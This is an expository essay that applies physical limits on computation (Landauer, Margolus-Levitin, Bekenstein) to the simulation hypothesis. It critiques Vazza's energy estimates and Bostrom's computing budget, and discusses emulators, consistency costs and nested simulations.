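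Reversible machines still produce some heat because they make errors. Correcting an error means moving unwanted information into the surroundings, and Landauer's limit applies to each bit of it. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that if each operation goes wrong with a small probability *ε*, then *t* operations produce about *t* × *ε* × log(1/*ε*) bits to dispose of. With one error in 10¹⁵ operations, the heat is 20 trillion times less than if every operation erased a bit, but at any nonzero error rate it keeps accumulating as the machine runs.

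### Speed

A working bit must switch between two orthogonal states, meaning states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that a system's energy limits how fast it can switch between such states.

The proof is short. Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies *E*ₙ, each with a probability *p*ₙ. Over a time *t*, each part turns like a clock hand through an angle *E*ₙ*t*/*ħ*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. The starting state and the later state are orthogonal when the hands cancel out, so that the average of their cosines and the average of their sines, weighted by *p*ₙ, are both zero. For any angle *x* of zero or more,

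cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/*π*)(*x* + sin *x*).

Averaging this over all the hands makes the cosine and sine terms vanish and leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/*πħ*, where *E* is the average energy above the system's lowest possible energy. The switch therefore takes at least *πħ*/2*E* seconds, and the system can make at most

2*E*/*πħ*

switches per second. One joule allows 6 × 10³³. A system that runs through a long series of different states, instead of going back and forth between two, manages only half as many.

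Real machines would fall short of the Margolus-Levitin limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches it. The paper excludes any system that, because of randomness such as that from leftover heat, has some chance of being found in each of its possible states.

However, *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that can perform any number of logic gates in about the time its energy would allow for flipping one bit. The system is spread over many stages of the computation at once, so it hardly ever moves from one state to a fully distinguishable one. The design needs an additional qubit for every gate. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that a real limit also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can pack information and how fast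 signals travel. Nearly every estimate of what an advanced civilisation could compute, including those below, treats 2*E*/*πħ* as a limit on operations, so it relies on an assumption that the theorem doesn't prove.

### Memory

Jacob Bekenstein found the limit on memory by imagining a box dropped into a black hole. Say the box has energy *E* and radius *R*. Once it is inside, its entropy has disappeared from the outside world, so the black hole's entropy must rise by at least as much, or total entropy would have fallen. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, with *kc*³/4*Għ* for each unit of area, where *c* is the speed of light and *G* is the strength of gravity. If somebody lowers the box gently before letting go, the area grows by only 8*πGER*/*c*⁴. Multiplying the two shows that the box can't have held more entropy than

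2*πkER*/*ħc*.

Dividing the entropy bound by *k* ln 2 converts it to bits. The gravitational constant cancels out of the formula, and later work suggests that the bound doesn't depend on gravity. *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Casini, 2008) argues that a precise version of the bound holds automatically in quantum field theory, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) traces it to quantum mechanics and special relativity.

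### Lloyd's kilogram

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the physical limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To estimate its memory, Lloyd counted the states available to that much energy as light filling a litre, and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Bekenstein's bound would allow more than 10⁴² bits in the same space, so even matter at its most extreme may store far less than the bound allows.

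This "ultimate laptop" could simulate one second of the glass of water in less than a millionth of a second. It would also be a ball of plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, because all of its mass has to become usable energy. To avoid overheating, it could make no more than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun, through the surface of a one-litre volume. Light would take ten billion times longer to cross it than a bit takes to flip, so nearly all of its operations would have to involve only nearby bits.

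Lloyd also considered a less extreme machine that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter. It would hold 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits the accuracy of any clock, which slows the ultimate laptop by a factor of a thousand to a billion, but the ordinary-matter machine by a factor of only about ten. A one-tonne version of the ordinary-matter machine could store the position and velocity of every atom in the glass of water and would simulate the glass in real time, or at worst ten times slower.

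### Vazza's three simulations

Vazza's 2025 paper uses these limits to examine whether a universe like ours could simulate ours. Bekenstein's bound gives the largest number of bits that a region could contain, and Landauer's limit then gives the energy needed to erase that many bits once. Vazza assumes a computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The energies are in ergs, and ten million ergs make a joule.

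| What Vazza simulates | Smallest length (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy to erase it once (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, to the Planck length | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, "low resolution" | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

All the matter and energy in the visible universe come to about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs, and the first simulation needs 3 × 10³⁰ times that much. Nobody in this debate defends simulating the universe at that scale. The shortfall is so large because the calculation uses the upper limit on how much information the universe could hold. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the universe's matter and radiation hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. Erasing those once would take under 10⁷⁵ ergs, well within the supply, but storing them would still take a host about as big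 as the universe.

Simulating the Earth down to the Planck length would take energy equivalent to the mass of about 140,000 Suns. Vazza compares this to converting all the stars of a globular cluster into energy, and a similar amount would be needed again at every time step. The simulation would also need 10²⁸ times as much memory as Anders Sandberg's detailed design for a computer the size of Jupiter, which holds about 10⁴⁷ bits.

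But 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits is the most that anything with the Earth's mass and radius could hold, and rock holds far less. The entropy of ordinary solids and liquids is around ten bits per atom, so the Earth, with 10⁵⁰ atoms, contains roughly 10⁵¹ bits. A quantum host would need about that many qubits to represent it. Vazza anticipates a version of this objection, and mentions having once described the large-scale structure of the universe in a few times 10¹⁶ bits, but finds it implausible that the totals could fall by several orders of magnitude. For the Earth, ordinary thermodynamics suggests a reduction of about 24 orders of magnitude.

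### Rebuilding the low-resolution figure

The third simulation matters most, because Vazza offers it as the least that simulators could get away with. The calculation goes as follows.

The simulation must be fine enough to agree with every experiment done on Earth. The most energetic cosmic rays would require the finest detail, but they stop in the top hundred kilometres of air, so a host could treat the rest of the planet more coarsely. Neutrinos pass through the whole planet, so Vazza takes the wavelength of the most energetic one detected so far as the smallest length the simulation must resolve throughout the Earth. That neutrino had about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which gives a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres. Dividing the Planck-scale total by the square of the ratio of this wavelength to the Planck length gives 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits.

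Vazza then chooses the fastest possible computer with that much memory, a black hole just big enough to hold the data. It weighs 8.8 × 10¹⁷ kilograms and has a radius of about a nanometre. Depending on its temperature, it performs between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second. Each time step of the simulation is the 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds light takes to cross one neutrino wavelength, so a simulated second contains 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. At one operation per bit per step, each simulated second takes between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds to compute.

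Vazza gives these as 14 million and 100 million years. The first figure is wrong, since 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds is 1.3 million years. The formula for the black hole's mass also omits a factor of about 18 that Lloyd includes, and including it makes the black hole about a quarter as heavy. Applying the speed limit directly to this lighter black hole gives 11 million years per simulated second, so the simulation is still infeasible after both errors are corrected.

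The assumptions matter far more. Dividing the Earth into cells one neutrino wavelength across would produce 6 × 10⁸⁹ cells, and Vazza's total of 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits allows one bit for every 3 × 10³⁸ of them. That is far too few for such a grid, so it is hard to say what the bits describe. Simulating a neutrino doesn't require the grid anyway. Physicists already use ordinary computers to calculate how high-energy neutrinos cross the Earth. They follow the particle along its path and use the density of the rock to work out its chance of hitting something. They need the details of a collision only if it happens near a detector.

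Vazza also tests the time step, which has the same weakness. If the host only has to match the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory, which Vazza puts at 10⁻²⁰ seconds, the same tiny black hole needs between 40 and 10,000 seconds per simulated second, instead of millions of years. Vazza still objects that the erasures would need 10⁴⁴ to 10⁴⁷ ergs per second, up to the output of a bright quasar, passing steadily through something smaller than a virus.

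That objection assumes that the host erases bits as it computes. Vazza acknowledges reversible computing in a footnote but says irreversible steps are unavoidable, both for operations such as AND and for error correction. However, a Toffoli gate can perform AND reversibly. Error correction does require irreversible steps, but the heat they produce depends on the error rate, not on the total number of operations. Cannon (2025) made this point in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* but did not quantify it.

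### A heavier host

The simulators could use a larger black hole than they need to hold the data. The total rate of computation depends only on the total energy, so adding mass raises the rate in proportion. Vazza is right that dividing the work among many processors gains nothing, but that comparison keeps the host's mass fixed.

The low-resolution Earth needs 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits × 2.4 × 10³¹ steps, or 4 × 10⁸² operations, per simulated second. At Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for each kilogram, the speed limit alone gives these times:

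| Mass of the host | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Vazza's black hole | 2.7 million years |
| The Earth | 5 months |
| Jupiter | 11 hours |
| The Sun | 37 seconds |
| 37 Suns | 1 second |

So the geological timescales come from choosing a very small host. These figures are best cases, in which all of the host's mass does useful work. A host with the Sun's mass, made of ordinary matter and running at Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, would take 64,000 years to simulate one second.

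Heat is a much harder problem. If the host erases one bit per operation at 2.7 kelvin, each simulated second releases 10⁶⁷ ergs, equivalent to the mass of nearly six trillion Suns, or several times the mass of the Milky Way. Making the host heavier doesn't help, because the heat depends on the number of erasures. Vazza's conclusion therefore holds for a machine that erases bits as it works.

If the simulators can use one year of a Sun-like star's output for each simulated second, a reversible host could make no more than about one error in 10²⁸ operations. Error-correcting codes don't relax this requirement, because correcting the errors is what produces the heat. None of the three limits rules out such a low error rate, but no known device comes close to it.

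The heat also has to escape. A surface only slightly warmer than the radiation around it gives off very little, so shedding a star's output at 3 degrees would take a sphere with a radius of about half a light-year. A signal would take about a year to cross it. Light crosses the real Earth in 0.04 seconds, but if the simulated Earth is spread through the whole host, simulating that crossing would take at least about a year. One simulated second would then take more than 20 years, and ten thousand years of history would take over 6 trillion years. Making the host smaller and hotter shortens the delay, but each error then releases more heat.

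A coarser simulation is much more feasible. Following the Earth's atoms with the simple force formulas used for the glass of water takes 10⁶⁸ to 10⁶⁹ operations per simulated second. A host made of ordinary matter, with a mass of 5 to 50 Jupiters, could run this in real time and store the data. If it erased one bit per operation, it would use up between 1% and 15% of the Sun's mass every second, so it too would have to be reversible. But it could tolerate far more errors. Physical law seems to permit a faithful atom-scale simulation of the Earth, at least in this crude classical form, but to make one at the scale of neutrino wavelengths nearly useless.

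### Does the paper miss the point?

Vazza's published critics don't dispute the arithmetic. Edge and Brown, in their essay on the exchange, call the three conclusions "likely correct", but object that Bostrom never proposed any of these simulations. They argue that an electron dropping to a lower energy level must give off light when a physicist checks, but the unobserved interior of the Earth needn't be simulated at all.

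Besides replying that such critiques miss the point, Bostrom makes an argument that would hold even if Vazza's sums were wrong. With any given computing budget, simulators could run vastly more simplified simulations than comprehensive ones, so someone who is simulated should expect to be in a simplified one, even if comprehensive ones are possible. This argument relies on simplified simulations being convincing, and Bostrom's own budget relies on generating detail on demand to make them so. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological...*, a later preprint, likewise proposes a simulation driven by events and observers, modelled on how living things process information.

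Vazza's limits do not rule out simulating a single deceived brain. In part of one paragraph near the end of the paper, Vazza claims that simulating a shared world "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the planet. Edge and Brown are right that no calculation supports this claim.

In another footnote, Vazza lets the simulators fake the experiences of up to a thousand astronauts, and allows them a "modest amount" of extra computing to invent data for astronomers. A neutrino telescope also produces data. If the simulators can invent a convincing galaxy for one telescope, the paper needs to explain why they can't invent convincing flashes of light for another.

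The best argument for escalation is that experimenters, besides reading instruments, build lasers, reactors and computer chips that work only because of physics at very small scales, and use them to build other devices. Each device adds something that the host must get right. But the computation this requires grows with the number of devices and experiments rather than with the size and mass of the planet, as Vazza's figure does. A civilisation would have to fill much of the Earth with delicate apparatus before the computation approached that figure. Vazza seems right that shared experiments increase the computation, but has given no reason to think that they increase it to 10⁵¹ bits.

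Edge and Brown also overreach, because the number of bits in a result indicates very little about how much computing it takes to produce. Their essay cites an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. It suggests that experience may therefore take little computing, though it concedes that even those 10 bits might take a lot. For example, whether it will rain tomorrow is a single bit, but forecasters use supercomputers to predict it.

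Vazza answered the commentary on Mastodon in April 2026, joking that the two sides could tell each other "you miss the point" forever. Vazza attributed the disagreement to a clash of scholarly cultures, and admitted finding no way to test either the single-brain version or a simulation run from an entirely different universe.

### Hosts with different physics

All three limits contain constants of nature. The speed limit has *ħ* in its denominator, so if *ħ* were a thousand times smaller, each joule would allow a thousand times as many operations per second. Bekenstein's bound would rise by the same factor. Without quantum mechanics, neither limit would exist, and a single particle's position could in principle store infinitely many digits.

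Vazza explored part of this range by generating a million imaginary universes. Each kept our laws but had random values for six constants, including *ħ*, *c* and the strength of gravity. A universe passed if it could run the low-resolution Earth in real time, scaled to its own age, on roughly the power of one nuclear reactor, scaled in a similar way. Many combinations passed, all with constants that differ from ours by orders of magnitude. Vazza did not check which of them could contain stars or living things.

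The simulators' universe might also have different physical laws from ours. Vazza compares our position to that of conscious creatures inside the video game *Pac-Man*. They might work out that their world is made of pixels, and even guess correctly that it is a simulation, but they would measure energy in Power Pellets and have no reason to think of gravity or a third dimension. Bostrom similarly suggests that the simulators' physics might allow far more powerful computers than ours does.

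Supposing that the simulators have different physics can weaken Bostrom's argument, however, because the argument relies on evidence about what our own descendants could build, and that evidence comes from physics as we observe it. Bostrom defends using this evidence by saying that either we are not simulated, in which case it is accurate, or we are, in which case the simulators' world evidently permits simulations. This defence works as long as civilisations like ours could run convincing simulations on computers that obey our laws. If such simulations required some alien physics instead, nobody could estimate how many worlds with that physics exist or how many simulations they run, so there would be no numbers to put into Bostrom's formula. Cannon, who defends the simulation hypothesis, accepts this, writing that the stranger the imagined physics is, the less it implies about what we could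 do ourselves.

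## Simulating only what observers can see

Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed for each simulated history is low because it counts almost nothing except brains. The brain figure is easy to check, but the figure for the surroundings is much harder to check because nobody has built a simulation that computes only what the scientists living in it can observe.

### The computation for the brains

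Bostrom multiplies four numbers in a footnote:

100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds per year × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷) operations per brain per second.

The lower brain figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He estimated the computation needed to reproduce the part of the retina that enhances contrast, a well-understood piece of nervous tissue, and scaled it up to a whole brain. The upper figure is based on the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and how often they fire.

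The first three numbers multiply to 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human experience, so the total is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. The footnote gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is 15 times too low. A 2001 draft by Bostrom contains the same error, also uses a year of only 3 million seconds, and gives 10³² to 10³⁵.

The slip doesn't affect the argument, because the computer running the simulation is so fast. Bostrom assumes that a computer with the mass of a large planet performs 10⁴² operations per second, Robert Bradbury's rough estimate based only on known design principles. Even with the highest estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, it could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in 15 millionths of a second.

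Brains may need more computation than Bostrom allowed for. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, cite estimates of up to about 10²⁰ operations per second for one mind. Bostrom later suggested, in the podcast episode *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, storing perhaps a thousand numbers for each synapse. With 10¹⁴ synapses, each updated a thousand times a second, that also comes to 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, the host could still run more than 60 complete histories every second.

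The podcast's presenter, the physicist Sean Carroll, wondered whether a computer would need almost as many atoms to simulate a mind as the brain contains. The estimate would still hold in that case. A host with the Earth's mass has enough atoms for about 4 × 10²⁴ brains, which at normal speed would together have 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of experience in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The estimate fails if the program has to track every atom's motion in the brain. That would take around 10⁴⁴ operations per brain per second, and the same host would need tens of thousands of times the present age of the universe to finish one history.

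The same holds for everything outside the brain. Simulating one second of a glass of water atom by atom takes over 600,000 times as many operations as Bostrom's highest estimate for simulating every human mind that ever lived. His estimate therefore depends on the host almost never having to simulate things atom by atom.

### Making the surroundings cheap

Bostrom would leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. Stars and galaxies need only the few properties that people can observe from Earth or spacecraft. The host may need to simulate buildings, trees and other large objects in inhabited places continuously, but it fills in their microscopic detail on demand. If it makes a mistake, the simulators go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation from there.

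In the FAQ, Bostrom compares this to video games, which draw only what the player can see. Some also use procedural generation, in which a fixed rule creates the landscape as the player reaches it. The same rule and starting number always produce the same hill, so the program doesn't have to store the hill, though it does have to store any hole the player digs in it.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Simulation Inferences* adds that a simulation can also save computation by reusing earlier results. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. Bill Gosper's Hashlife program runs the game by storing recurring patterns and what they turn into, so it can skip many steps at once. This works best in orderly worlds, because the program can only reuse results for patterns that recur.

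Branwen also compares programs that imitate old game consoles on ordinary computers. An early, somewhat inaccurate imitation of the Nintendo Entertainment System ran on a 25-megahertz processor, but people had to modify the games to run on it. A much more accurate one needs 1,600 megahertz. Imitating the later Super Nintendo takes 300 to 3,000 megahertz, depending on accuracy. Somebody also imitated the 1972 game *Pong* transistor by transistor. That version runs at no more than ten frames per second on a 3,000-megahertz processor, though players see much the same bat and ball as in other versions.

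### What working simulations leave out

In *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale*, Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues (2025) simulated the history of a cube of the universe 15.3 billion light-years wide. Their simulation, Frontier-E, followed four trillion particles for 196 hours on nearly all of the Frontier supercomputer. Even if it had run at its peak speed the whole time, it would have used fewer than 4 × 10²³ operations. Simulating one second of the glass of water would take at least 10¹⁹ times as many.

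The cube takes so little computation because each particle represents a huge mass. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier-E* page, each gas particle has the mass of about 300 million Suns, and each dark matter particle has the mass of more than a billion. The simulation can't show anything as small as a star, so it uses formulas to approximate the birth of stars, their explosions and the black holes at the centres of galaxies. The team adjusted those formulas until the results agreed with real observations. Including gas made the run 16 times longer than one with gravity alone. Xinhua's *Scientists create largest-ever cosmological simulation as new window into universe* (2026) reports that HyperMillennium is the largest yet. It has slightly more particles than the cube, 4.2 trillion, but they are all dark matter.

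This supports Bostrom's point about distant objects. Galaxies take little computation to simulate for observers who see them only from far away. Most of the computation goes into simulating ordinary matter at close range.

*Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) reports that atom-by-atom simulations usually cover hundreds of nanometres, for nanoseconds to microseconds. The record runs are much bigger. *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy* (Suo, 2026) used up to 45,000 graphics processors and cut the time per atom and step by a factor of 1,000 compared with a prize-winning program from six years earlier. But a trillion atoms of water would fill a cube only about two thousandths of a millimetre wide, and the glass holds 25 trillion times as many.

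To simulate anything larger for longer, scientists have to skip the vibrations of the atoms. Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) describes a model of a bacterium with only about 500 genes. The model covers the cell's whole life cycle of 105 minutes, with the molecules in realistic positions, and one run takes two graphics processors four to six days. The cell contains roughly six billion atoms. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, following them all for 105 minutes would take the supercomputer LineShine about half a million years. The team didn't need to follow the atoms to study how the cell grows and divides. It left out some molecular interactions and used microscope images of real cells to constrain the growth, as Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a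 computer in 4D*.

All these scientists chose their questions first and then left out whatever didn't affect the answers. Simulators who want to fool a biologist inside the simulation can't do this in advance, because the biologist chooses the questions. They have to notice each new question and add the detail it requires, consistently with every answer they have given before.

### Learned emulators and where they fail

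A learned emulator can replace the most demanding part of a simulation. Hirashima, Harada and colleagues (2025), in *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy*, used one to simulate the Milky Way with 300 billion particles, with every star particle lighter than the Sun. This had been impractical because the hot gas around exploding stars changes so quickly that the program would need time steps of about 100 years to simulate a billion years.

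The team trained a neural network on separate, detailed simulations of exploding stars. When a star in the simulated galaxy is about to explode, the program sends the gas from a surrounding cube, about 200 light-years wide, to a separate set of processors. The network runs there and predicts the gas's density, temperature and motion 100,000 years later. The rest of the galaxy can then advance in steps of 2,000 years. The team reports that star formation rates and the spread of gas densities and temperatures match those of conventional simulations.

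While the network works, the main program carries on as though the star had never exploded. Fifty steps later, it replaces the gas with the predicted aftermath. For astronomers inside this galaxy, the explosion would have no effect on the gas for 100,000 years, and then the gas would change all at once. Real astronomers have photographed the Crab Nebula, the remains of a star that people saw explode in 1054, and measured how its gas has spread since. A host could fill in the missing years for one nebula, but it would have to do so for every explosion that anyone studies.

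Climate emulators save a similar amount of computation. Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2023) reported in *ACE* that their emulator of a global atmosphere model ran nearly 100 times faster than the original and remained stable for 100 simulated years. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), a learned weather model, makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while a conventional forecast can take hours on a supercomputer.

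However, these models do worst in situations that were rare or missing in their training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a weather model on data with all the strongest hurricanes removed. It could no longer forecast the most violent class of storm, and predicted weaker ones instead. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. A host that relies on emulators would need examples of nearly everything its inhabitants might encounter or build.

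Learned weather models can also miss the effects of very small causes. Selz and Craig (2023) tested one in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* A tiny disturbance grows very quickly at first in physics-based models, but it did not in the learned model, which would wrongly suggest that the weather can be forecast indefinitely far ahead. A meteorologist might notice this flaw by comparing many pairs of nearly identical days, but not from any single forecast.

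A network also doesn't obey conservation laws unless its training or design makes it. Hirashima and colleagues guarantee that no gas appears or vanishes by putting back exactly as many particles as they took out. They don't guarantee the same for energy and momentum, but they checked that the network's errors were smaller than those of a coarse conventional simulation. Watt-Meyer and colleagues found that ACE nearly conserved the moisture in the air without being forced to. That may be accurate enough for a climate study, but an inhabitant with good instruments could detect small losses by adding them up over years.

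Generative world models come closest to simulating only appearances. They produce the pictures that a person would see while moving through a scene, without calculating the physics behind them. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, responds in real time and keeps its scenes consistent for a few minutes. If the user looks away from a tree and back, the tree is usually still there, but the model's visual memory reaches back only about a minute.

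None of these failures sets a permanent limit. Bostrom assumes that the simulators are superintelligent and have had a long time to perfect their methods. They could switch from an emulator to a physics calculation whenever the emulator was unreliable, but they would need a way to detect this and would still need the computing power to run the physics calculation.

### The price of consistency

A very large computer could easily store what the inhabitants have seen. Bostrom estimates that a person's senses can take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second. Recording everything that every human ever saw, heard and felt would therefore take 1.5 × 10²⁸ bits, and Sandberg's design for a Jupiter-sized computer holds about 10⁴⁷. That leaves ample room for data from instruments and archives. A keyed function that reproduces the same random-looking detail on demand would reduce the storage further.

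Making new detail agree with the stored records is much harder. Suppose the scientist with the silicon flake measures how well it conducts electricity, heats it and measures again. In a faithful simulation, the results agree automatically because they all come from the same atoms. An appearance-only host has to work backwards to an arrangement of atoms that would produce all the results, or use a theory that predicts them without modelling atoms. Working backwards can take far more computation than a faithful simulation of the flake, because the host may have to simulate many arrangements.

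Small causes with large effects are less of a problem for a simulation than they seem, because its inhabitants have no original history to compare it with. Bostrom told Carroll that a particle moving by the tiniest distance might change what somebody says a day later, but the simulation only has to make the remark plausible.

But some small events leave records that observers can check later. During an epidemic, laboratories read the genomes of viruses from millions of patients. The mutations fit into a family tree, and the tree fits what people know about who infected whom. A host that invented each genome separately would get the tree wrong. It must track the virus as it passes from person to person, including people nobody has tested yet. That takes far less work than simulating atoms, but the host has to do it before anyone looks. Turchin and colleagues mention another case, in which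 cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory. These errors became much rarer when an experimenter moved a computer into a shielded underground bunker, so the host must make the rate of random faults depend on a machine's shielding.

If the observers are part of the simulation, the host can pause the whole world while it prepares what they will see, so it doesn't need to anticipate quickly where they will look. Instruments are harder to anticipate than people. A robotic telescope may record a flash at night and alert a second telescope, which turns to look before any human is awake. The host can postpone inventing the flash only if nothing else depends on it. So it must fill in detail whenever an event nobody sees would affect something it is already tracking, which happens much more often than somebody looks through a microscope.

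How much this adds depends mostly on how much matter the host must simulate atom by atom. Suppose a million laboratories each study a silicon flake like the one in the electron microscope, and the host simulates every flake continuously for a century. Each flake takes about 10²⁵ operations per second, so the total is 3 × 10⁴⁰ operations. This is about 2,000 times Bostrom's highest figure for the brains, but the planet-sized host would still finish in a thirtieth of a second. If each laboratory has a cubic millimetre of silicon instead, the host needs 5,000 years. Bostrom's conclusion can therefore still hold with a great deal of microscopic science, as long as the host rarely has to simulate every atom in anything large enough to see.

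Rerunning the simulation corrects occasional mistakes. Frontiere and colleagues needed a similar safeguard because machines like Frontier typically break down every few hours. Their program saved a complete copy of its state after each of its 625 main steps and deleted old copies as it went. Each copy was 150 to 180 terabytes, yet all reading and writing of data took only 2.6% of the running time.

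Contradictions discovered late take more computation to fix. If someone finds that a photograph of a star from 1990 contradicts one from 2020, the host must rerun 30 years of the simulation or alter the photographs or people's memories. Suppose observers discover an average of *m* contradictions, at random, in each 30-year run. The chance that a new run contains none is e⁻ᵐ, so the host needs about eᵐ attempts on average. That is about 20 attempts for three contradictions and nearly 500 million for 20. Rerunning is therefore practical only for a simulation that already produces very few contradictions.

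### Simulated computers

Bostrom accepts that the host must represent the inhabitants' computers continuously, and notes that these machines might eventually take more computation than the brains. Simulating eight billion brains takes between 8 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²⁶ operations per second. If the host uses one operation for each operation of a simulated computer, simulating between 360,000 and 360 million machines like LineShine would take as much computation as the brains. But Bostrom suggests representing computers down to their logic elements. If each arithmetic operation involves 10,000 logic elements, a round number chosen for illustration, between 36 and 36,000 LineShines would be enough.

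The host can usually avoid the higher figure. Branwen describes QEMU, a program that lets one type of computer run software written for another. QEMU doesn't simulate any transistors. It translates the instructions in chunks and saves the translations for reuse, which can make it almost as fast as the original machine. However, people can run one imitation machine inside another, and Branwen argues that the host would find it increasingly hard to work out what such a stack of programs was computing and to shorten the work. It must then run every layer in full.

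Simulated computers also become more powerful over time. If the inhabitants began with the equivalent of one LineShine and doubled their computing power every two years, they would match the planet-sized host in less than 160 years. The host could run their world more slowly without their noticing, but it would still have to perform the same number of operations.

### Simulations inside simulations

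The inhabitants might use their computers to run simulations of their own, whose inhabitants might do the same. The original host has to perform all the computation. If every history contains 1,000 simulated histories, each taking 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, the fifth level alone takes 1.5 × 10⁵² operations, or about 475 years on the planet-sized host. The tenth level takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ years. These estimates optimistically assume that simulating one computer inside another adds no extra work.

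Bostrom answers that the simulators can intervene. They could prevent a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or end it soon after it starts to, perhaps while keeping its people alive in another simulation. Most civilisations would then be "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run any real simulations themselves. Bostrom had already concluded in 2003 that if simulating even one advanced civilisation takes too much computation, we should expect our own simulation to stop when we are about to become one.

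Carroll turned this structure into an objection in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), crediting the idea to a young audience member at a conference. A simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one that simulates it, so each further level has lower resolution. At some level, the inhabitants can't run realistic simulations. Most observers live at that level, because each civilisation above it runs many simulations. If we are typical observers, we should therefore expect to be unable to simulate civilisations, which contradicts the argument's initial assumption that simulating them is fairly easy. Carroll concludes that one of the premises must be false, and particularly doubts that we should consider ourselves typical.

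Bostrom's leaf nodes, which are civilisations unable to run simulations of their own, seem to escape the contradiction. The physics such a civilisation observes may allow the necessary computers, even though its simulators always stop it before it can run a simulation. Its scientists would then be right that these computers are possible, and mistaken only in expecting to build them.

On the podcast, Carroll argued that low-resolution simulations are easier to run, so most observers should find themselves in the "clunkiest versions of reality". Bostrom replied that the benefits of a simulation matter as well as the computation it needs, and that the most common reasons for running simulations might require higher resolution. Turchin and colleagues expect simulations that need little computation to be the most numerous, but think glitches may be less well controlled in them.

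This affects Bostrom's formula, because the *x* in *x*/(*x* + 1) should count only simulations that look as consistent as our world does. Suppose that for each original history there are 1,000 simulations with obvious flaws and one convincing simulation, all with the same number of people. Then 99.9% of people are simulated. But we seem to be among the people who see no obvious flaws, and only half of those are simulated. A planet-sized host could run about 30 histories a second with the million silicon flakes, so *x* might still be very large. With the million cubic millimetres, it could run only one century of history every 5,000 years, so the simulators would need a great many planets to make *x* large.

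Smaller simulations don't obviously reduce the computation needed per observer. Bostrom considers simulating just one person, surrounded by "shadow-people" simulated in only enough detail to be convincing. Such a simulation has to keep only one observer's experiences consistent. But matching the number of observers in one simulation of all human history would take 100 billion of these simulations, each with its own surroundings. Bostrom also doubts that a convincing shadow-person would take much less computation than a real one.

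Nested simulations might also accumulate errors. Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that glitches should be more common at deeper levels, since each level can add programming mistakes and all levels depend on the same limited host. If we are simulated, we could still be many levels down, because the number of simulations also grows from level to level. If each civilisation runs *b* simulations and a fraction *s* of them add no visible glitches, the number of glitch-free simulations *n* levels down is (*bs*)ⁿ. With 1,000 simulations each and 1% free of new glitches, that number increases tenfold per level. If one in 2,000 is free of them, it halves. Harris thinks we have no reliable way to estimate such figures.

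Harris's main conclusion is that advanced civilisations will probably choose not to run simulations with conscious inhabitants. Any civilisation that might itself be simulated risks overloading the computer it depends on, or alarming simulators who want to prevent an overload. Even if its own simulations are small, their inhabitants may run others. Bostrom suggests ending nested simulations early, but Turchin and colleagues report Preston Greene's argument that simulators who adopt this policy have more or less sentenced themselves to death, since they are probably in such a simulation themselves.

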